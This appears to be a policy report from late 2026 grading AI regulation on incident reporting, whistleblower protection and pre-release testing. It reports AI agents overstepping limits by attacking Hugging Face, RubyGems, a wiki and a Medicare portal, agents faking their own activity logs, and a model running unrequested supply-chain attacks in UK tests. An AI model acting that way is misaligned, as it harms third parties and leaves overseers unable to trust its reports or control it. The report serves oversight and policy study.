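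The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and told the public that week. It had noticed irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, but OpenAI had limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded.

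Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of California's SB 53, so no duty applied under that law. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. Deception was the only remaining ground on which the law might have applied. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is open to argument. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Some agents also faked parts of their own activity logs without being asked to.

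If the exclusion doesn't apply, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the faked logs showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. LawAI says that developers can't make that judgement with confidence, and a company that would rather not report has an incentive to decide that they didn't. The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal one that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, and it isn't publicly known whether OpenAI trained it with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it didn't, SB 53 would not have required a report on that model even if people had died. A register of models would have shown in advance whether the model passed that threshold.

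Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including cases where a model acted autonomously against its user's wishes. But an incident counted only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could still have disputed whether the attack qualified. Wiener is probably right that SB 1047 would have been harder to avoid, and a developer unsure whether it had to report would have had more reason to do so.

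OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. LawAI thinks it had a duty to do so, but only under the Commission's broader reading of "serious incident". The internal model could not have triggered the duty alone, because it was not on the market. But the attack also involved agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released publicly on 9 July, two days before the attack began. If LawAI is right, the Code gave OpenAI until 25 July to send its first report.

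Other incidents came to light later, some of them older than the attack on Hugging Face.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems, a registry of software packages | May | Publicly known only after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI did not report it to the EU |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German wiki | May | Outside researchers found it; Reuters linked it to OpenAI in early September | OpenAI filed a report with the EU |
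| OpenAI agents access a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June | OpenAI told Australia on 10 September | OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | OpenAI told the EU; California required no report |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | California required no report |

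The Australian case took longest to reach the government concerned, with twelve weeks between the access and OpenAI's notification. California's 15-day deadline did not apply because the incident involved no deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The five-day European limit may have applied if the model was on the EU market and the breach was serious enough. Data-breach laws generally place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the records, which in this case first had to find out that an AI system had accessed its portal.

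OpenAI filed a report with the EU about the hijacked German wiki, but outside researchers had found the hijacking, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. This points to another weakness, since a deadline that runs from discovery gives companies a reason not to look hard for incidents. LawAI therefore wants California to require companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

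RubyGems is the hardest case to defend, because OpenAI did not report it to Brussels even though some of the packages that the agents uploaded tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did report the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. There are too few cases to establish a motive, and the uncertain definition gives OpenAI a reasonable excuse. But as a result, the regulator learned least about one of the earliest incidents, when a warning would have been most useful.

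### Attempts to close the gaps

On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to widen the definition so that companies would have to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026). The resulting November report proposes expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. It isn't binding, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

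The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. Under the current definition, even a 48-hour deadline would have produced no report on any of the incidents in the table. LawAI's proposed replacement lists events that a company can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack on its own, and makes them reportable whether or not anyone is harmed. It would also attach the duty to the developer, so small but capable models under 10^26 FLOP would be covered. Under the proposal, Cal OES could add new categories without new legislation and compel records and testimony after an incident.

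A reasonable objection to broader reporting is that an agency that receives hundreds of trivial reports may miss the serious one. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The objection is stronger against LawAI's proposal, which also covers near misses and anything the developer considers material to public safety. But the agency's problem in 2026 was that the law did not require developers to report even the most serious publicly known incidents. California could raise the reporting threshold later if the agency received too many reports to handle.

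In August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would improve on current law and cover the attack on Hugging Face, but the wording is narrower than LawAI's. It would not cover an agent that escaped and did nothing to a third party, or perhaps one that defaced a public wiki. Developers would also do the monitoring themselves, whereas Bengio and colleagues had asked regulators to mandate it as part of giving governments insight.

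The federal government has so far relied on warnings. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told companies in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

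The force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Companies may well comply anyway, since the government is a customer and can hurt a developer without passing a law, as it showed in June by restricting foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. But a company can't know when a notification is "delayed" if nobody has set a deadline. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would make incident reporting mandatory, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie.

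### SB 53 after its first year

The fullest study of the California law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), appeared on 10 November. Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Trust but Verify* describes the law, SB 53, as a way to gather evidence. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state lets them design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a role in checking it. The study calls SB 53 "a critical first step" and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois, but finds that California still has to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents. According to the study, officials' current choices about which companies the law covers and how to sort the incident reports will shape the state's approach for years.

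The study has close ties to the people it describes. One author now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, also advised the study. These ties give the group practical knowledge, and may make it more favorable to the law than an outsider would be.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, was more critical a year earlier. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Events in the summer of 2026 support ARI's argument on incidents. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face itself, and about the wiki from researchers and journalists. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the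 Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The disagreement is partly about the law's purpose. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 53 makes companies disclose documents they could previously have withheld, and the quarterly summaries give Cal OES some information about models that nobody outside the company has seen. But a developer decides which risks to assess and can tell the state less by assessing less, so this kind of transparency works best for companies that already intend to be open.

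### Grades

| | Registration | Monitoring of training and supercomputers | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Binding but narrower, withdrawn | Binding but narrower, withdrawn | Voluntary |
| US states | Binding but narrower | No action | Binding but narrower |
| European Union | Binding but narrower | Binding but narrower | Binding but narrower |
| United Kingdom | No action | No action | No action |
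| Developers | No grade | No grade | Voluntary |

The states' grade for registration is based on New York alone. The states get "no action" on monitoring because no state law lets officials observe a training run in progress, and the Californian recommendation on compute is neither a bill nor a draft rule. The EU's grade for monitoring is generous, since EU officials learn about large runs early and can demand documents but don't monitor the computers themselves.

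"Narrower" is a fairer grade than "binding as recommended" for incident reporting in California and the EU. The scientists asked for reporting so that governments could identify risks, but California's law required no report of the attack on Hugging Face, and European law clearly requires one only if a court accepts the Commission's reading. The case for the higher grade is that both mandate reporting and the scientists didn't define an incident. Developers are graded "voluntary" because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed incidents that no law required them to make public. They have no grade in the other columns because only a government can run a register or monitor an industry.

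## Whistleblower protection

Bengio and colleagues asked regulators to make whistleblower protection mandatory. California lets developers judge whether an event is a reportable incident, and if a company decides that it isn't, officials will probably hear of it only from someone who works there. By December 2026 California and the European Union had laws that protect some whistleblowers. A bill in Congress that would protect more of them had passed neither chamber after eighteen months.

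### Why ordinary law misses most safety concerns

Most whistleblower laws protect workers who report that their employer has broken the law. Few laws forbid a company to train or release an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An engineer who loses her job for warning a government agency that a model could do this may therefore have no legal claim.

In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Private-sector workers have only separate protections for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, none of them written for AI. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and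 warned the government.

Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the state whose general whistleblower law protects more than reports of lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) add an Illinois statute that protects good-faith reports of a "substantial and specific danger" and a federal law that protects railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Legislators who want to protect AI workers can therefore copy a standard that courts already know how to apply.

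### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Companies can also use contracts to silence people. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. After Vox published the terms, press coverage, with little help from the law, led OpenAI to release former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

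On 4 June 2024, two weeks after the *Science* paper, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who had all co-written the paper, endorsed it. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, and it asked AI companies to commit to four things:

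1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
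4. They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The letter asked companies to commit voluntarily to protecting whistleblowers, whereas the paper recommended that regulators require them to.

There is evidence that the letter influenced policy. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a panel of experts to advise California on frontier models. The panel's draft report cited the letter, according to CalMatters (2025). Kokotajlo said the draft "seems like progress to me".

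### What SB 53 protects

When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced that it protects whistleblowers who disclose "significant health and safety risks posed by frontier models". The clauses themselves are narrower:

- *Who.* The law protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee of a frontier developer whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
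- *What.* She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" has the same meaning as in the law's rules on incidents.
- *To whom.* She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.
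- *Contracts.* The developer may not adopt or enforce a policy or contract that prevents these disclosures.
- *Internal channel.* Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the person who reported a monthly update and brief officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone whom the report accuses.
- *Remedy.* A court can order a developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can award legal fees to an employee who wins.

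The law also makes it easier to prove retaliation, which employers rarely admit. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but SB 53 would probably not have helped her either way, because the concerns Sayidali and colleagues describe fall short of a catastrophic risk.

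The list of recipients leaves out journalists and the public, so the law does not meet the letter's third and fourth requests. The list also leaves out Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports. An employee who reports to Cal OES has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed who was eligible for protection. An early California Assembly committee analysis described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers who report risks or noncompliance", but a later Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. It also lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

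The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit founded by Koch that supports insiders at AI companies, found similar weaknesses in the advice from Newsom's panel. The panel wanted the state to protect employees at a minimum but left open whether to protect contractors. It did not call for a right to go public about imminent threats or for deadlines by which companies must respond to a report. SB 53 goes further than the panel on this last point by requiring monthly updates.

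SB 53's narrow definition of a whistleblower can reasonably be defended for employees, but not for contractors. California's general law already protects any employee who reports a violation, and SB 53 created new duties that a developer can violate. An engineer outside the safety team can therefore report under the older law if her company ignores its own published safety framework. Supporters can also point out that Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047, which covered contractors. But SB 53 and the older law both protect only employees, which leaves out the outside testers whom developers hire to look for dangerous capabilities.

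The November 2026 report to Newsom proposes extending the protection to contractors and former employees. This would restore what the legislature removed in 2025 and go somewhat further. According to CalMatters, Newsom has presented the report as a blueprint for legislation.

Connecticut passed its own law in 2026. A Colorado bill from the 2025 session, which the Institute for Law & AI quoted approvingly, would have protected warnings about a substantial risk to public safety "even if the developer is not out of compliance with any law". That wording addresses the Right to Warn letter's objection that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity.

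### The European Union

A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act applied it to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, trainees and job applicants. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and whoever receives the report normally has three months to respond. If nobody takes appropriate action in time, or if she has reason to believe the public is in imminent danger, she can go to the press. If she shows that she reported a breach and was then mistreated, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

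The directive comes closest to meeting the letter's fourth request, but it protects only reports of legal breaches, which leaves out warnings about dangers that break no law. The AI Act makes this less serious, because a developer that ignores a dangerous test result has probably broken its duty to reduce systemic risks. Such a breach is harder to establish for models that a company uses only internally.

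A bigger limitation is that most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where an EU directive is unlikely to get a fired employee her job back. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. American employees could use it, but their main protection would be anonymity.

### The federal bill

Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. Two more Republicans and three Democrats joined him as sponsors. Grassley's office argued in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies deter staff from talking to the government, including Congress.

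The Senate bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors who report either a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal state-of-the-art AI, or an "AI violation". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of that definition includes conduct that is legal but dangerous, and it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

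A worker could take such a report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress or a supervisor. If her employer retaliated, she could complain to the Secretary of Labor, then sue in federal court if she had no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. SB 53 specifies much less. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* contrasts it with the federal bill, which is modeled on well-regarded retaliation laws.

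The bill would not require companies to set up an anonymous reporting channel, and it offers no financial reward, unlike the programme for people who report securities fraud, as Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) points out. No contract could waive the rights it grants, but those rights don't include speaking to the press. Under the bill, OpenAI's exit agreement could not have stopped Kokotajlo from going to Congress, but his promise not to criticise the company in public would not have been cancelled.

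### What each law would give one contractor

Suppose a contractor testing models for a large Californian developer finds that one gives her expert help with making a pathogen more dangerous. The developer leaves the result out of its release documents and keeps the launch date. She sends the result to the authorities, and the developer ends her contract.

| Law | Does it cover a contractor? | Does her warning qualify? | What could she get? |
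|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | It would if she were an employee, since a pathogen could kill more than 50 people | Nothing, unless she persuades a court that she was really an employee |
| SB 53 with the November 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | An injunction and legal fees |
| New York's general law, if she worked there | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the danger is substantial and specific | Reinstatement and lost pay |
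| EU directive, if she worked in the EU | Yes | Yes, if she has reasonable grounds to think that the developer breached the AI Act | Remedies under national law, and in some cases a right to go public |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Yes | Yes, if the developer failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs |

If the contract paid $15,000 a month and she spent ten months without work, she would have lost $150,000. Under the federal bill she could recover $300,000, plus interest and legal costs. If she complained to the Secretary of Labor on 1 April and had no decision by 28 September, she could take the case to a jury. Under SB 53 as it stands she would probably recover nothing, even though the law defines covered employees by work such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and a contractor who knew this might well decide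 not to report.

### Why Congress moved slowly

The bill's sponsors include Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, would lead a House version. Even a bill with bipartisan support usually needs a committee to take it up, and the Senate sent this one to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions because it concerns employment. That committee is chaired by Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, not Grassley, and 22 groups sent Cassidy a letter asking for his support.

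Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September he tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's requests in the last week before the election campaign. The whistleblower bill was still pending on 5 November.

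Grassley's proposal also became tied up with larger and more divisive legislation. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte released in June with the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains its own whistleblower protections but would override state laws on how companies build AI models. Obernolte and Trahan later split it into eleven bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiations between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a co-sponsor of Grassley's bill, were at a standstill (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Negotiators have some reason to hold back the popular parts of a large package, because those parts help win votes for the rest.

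The bill's breadth may also have reduced support for it. It covers any employer engaged in commerce, so a hospital or bank that uses AI could face claims, as could OpenAI. I infer from the bill's text that business groups have a motive to oppose it, but I know of no evidence that they stopped it.

Sayidali and colleagues explain the delay by pointing out that Congress passed its best-known whistleblower protections for finance after disasters, with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act following the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act following the crash of 2008. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it did no comparable harm to voters' savings. Committee politics and the calendar explain more directly why a bill with sponsors from both parties was repeatedly delayed.

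The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The defence bill might still include the amendment, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls that bill's future uncertain. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and Bernie Sanders is likely to chair the committee that has held Grassley's bill, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Sanders told reporters that Congress was "way, way, way behind where it should be".

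### Grades

| | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Proposed only | Grassley's bill and the defence amendment |
| US states | Binding but narrower | SB 53, which leaves out contractors and most employees |
| European Union | Binding but narrower | The 2019 directive, which protects reports of breaches |
| United Kingdom | No action | No new protection for AI workers since 2023 |
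| Developers | Voluntary | OpenAI's release of former employees from their exit agreements |

The European grade is close to "binding as recommended", because the directive protects nearly everyone who might see a dangerous result. The British grade understates how well the law protects workers there. A 1998 act already covers workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if their employer has broken no law, but it was passed 25 years before the scientists' recommendation.

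## External testing and audits before release

Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to make developers admit outside auditors as soon as work on a model begins, and let them work on site, examine the model's internals ("white-box" access) and fine-tune it. By December 2026 no Western government had required this. Outside testers in the United States and Britain still needed an invitation from the developer, and usually got access only when a model was nearly finished. In November OpenAI agreed to let evaluators into its offices, but with limits on what they could see and publish.

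### What each kind of access can reveal

Most outside testers use a model much as a customer does, sending it tasks and reading its responses, but the scientists asked for more than this.

- *On-site access.* Auditors work in the developer's offices, where they can study models the developer may never release, read its records and ask engineers why they skipped a test.
- *White-box access.* Auditors can examine the model's weights and the internal calculations behind an answer. The scientists warned that tests of behaviour alone may fail because an advanced model might behave differently under evaluation.
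- *Fine-tuning access.* Besides exposing skills that a model's refusals hide, this shows what someone who stole the weights could get from it.
- *Access from the start.* Auditors can compare saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, to see when a dangerous capability appeared. They can also object before the company has a launch date to protect.

Outside testers also need enough time to catch rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, a tester who makes 500 runs has a 61% chance of never seeing it, and needs about 3,000 runs to cut that chance to 5%. Bengio and colleagues added that a model may show dangerous capabilities in one test but not in a slightly different one, so evaluations "cannot reliably rule them out". A test that finds no dangerous behavior is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds some.

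### Voluntary testing from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the Biden White House that they would have both their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release. Eight more made the same promise in September. None of them promised testers a minimum amount of time or any particular access.

OpenAI sometimes started external testing early. In the months before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries versions of the model from different stages of training, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But OpenAI chose the red-teamers and decided what to do about their findings.

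On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised the institute early access to the company's next frontier model. The institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies but had no power to delay a launch.

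The American and British institutes then tested two models together. In November 2024 they reported that publicly known jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the American institute's tests. In December they reported that OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Both institutes said their time and resources had been limited.

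The British institute's tests became more realistic. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. The testers built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, and estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to do it. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Nobody was defending the network, so the test doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

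On 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the institute reported on how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything. It tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack against simulated targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. Customers get the model with its filters on, but OpenAI's own staff and agents may use it without them.

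Outsiders have had a smaller part in fine-tuning tests. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this training as resource-intensive and reports that outside assessors reviewed the method. Such a review can find flaws in a test's design, but the reviewers have to trust the company to run the test properly.

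### Laws on testing and auditors

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but lets the developers do this themselves. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to use independent external evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model. The AI Office can also test models itself, whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

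Illinois is the first American state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, because a developer could train and release a model between audits. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill.

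California enacted laws in autumn 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for state-approved independent bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a register that AI auditors would have to join. As first drafted, neither bill required frontier developers to hire an auditor. The laws are still a sensible first step, because the state will need a way to recognise competent auditors if it ever requires audits.

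### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's order invites developers to show the government their most capable models early. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, called it a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. In the text that the White House published, the process has four steps:

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, using the classified test of cyber capabilities.
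2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.
4. The developer releases the model when it likes. The order gives no official the power to stop it.

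The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Thirty days was a compromise between the 90 days in the May draft and the 14 that some in the industry had wanted, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The company in the earlier example starts training on 1 February 2027 and finishes on 28 May. If it planned to give the model to partners on 1 August, government testers could start on 2 July under the order's timetable. That is 151 days after training began and 35 days after it ended, whereas the scientists wanted auditors present throughout.

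The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary framework for doing this. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration planned to discuss it with companies the next day. It still had not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There is some reason to keep the hacking test secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to fail it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on access, because outsiders need them to tell whether a company has taken part properly.

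### Does a release now need government approval?

In December 2026 the press carried the claim that developers now need government approval to release a frontier model, whatever the order says. There is some evidence for this. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a July CNBC report, cites two people who said that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September the administration wanted the British institute's tests to wait for an American review.

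A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. The order supports that claim as a matter of law. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but stresses how much machinery it sets up. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, so the request to restrict that model didn't keep it off the market for long.

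The reported cases concern who gets a model first and when, which is less than a veto over release, so "approval in practice" overstates what the government has been shown to do. But as the June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed, companies have good reasons to treat a government request as an order, and defying one would be a serious risk.

Even if the claim were entirely right, it would not meet the scientists' recommendation, which was for auditors to look for dangerous capabilities under published rules. An administration that relies on pressure can hold back a model for reasons unrelated to safety, or allow the release of a dangerous one from a company it likes. A formal power to block releases would need an act of Congress, and Congress had not passed one.

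### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, covers the controls inside a developer. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 promises, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers:

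- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work and receives the reports.

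The external auditor checks whether a company's controls operate properly. An auditor could report that a monitoring system works as designed even if the design misses the most dangerous behaviour. The 2023 promises at least concerned tests of the models themselves. Unlike those promises, however, the accord covers training as well as release.

Trump called the accord morally binding. According to Crowell & Moring, the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the promises into law. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the firm thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

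Trump created the Super Intelligence Force five days later, on 4 October. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, Emil Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. On 3 December, members of the force met the companies and settled some dates, which CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
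|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for internal controls on alignment and unexpected access to other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and the standards for that auditor to apply were due a month later.

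The accord also leaves open who is qualified to be an auditor. In *Schellman CEO* (Fortune, 2026), Avani Desai asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules, but her question is still a fair one. A company could satisfy the accord's wording with either a respected research group or a consultancy that has never tested a frontier model.

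### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These pledges were the closest any developer had come to what the scientists asked for, because an employee can see a model in training and ask colleagues about it.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, with three research groups that test AI systems (Apollo Research, METR and Transluce) and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four would independently evaluate alignment (whether models do what their developers intend), safeguards and monitoring.

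| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can withhold information and selects the staff they may interview |
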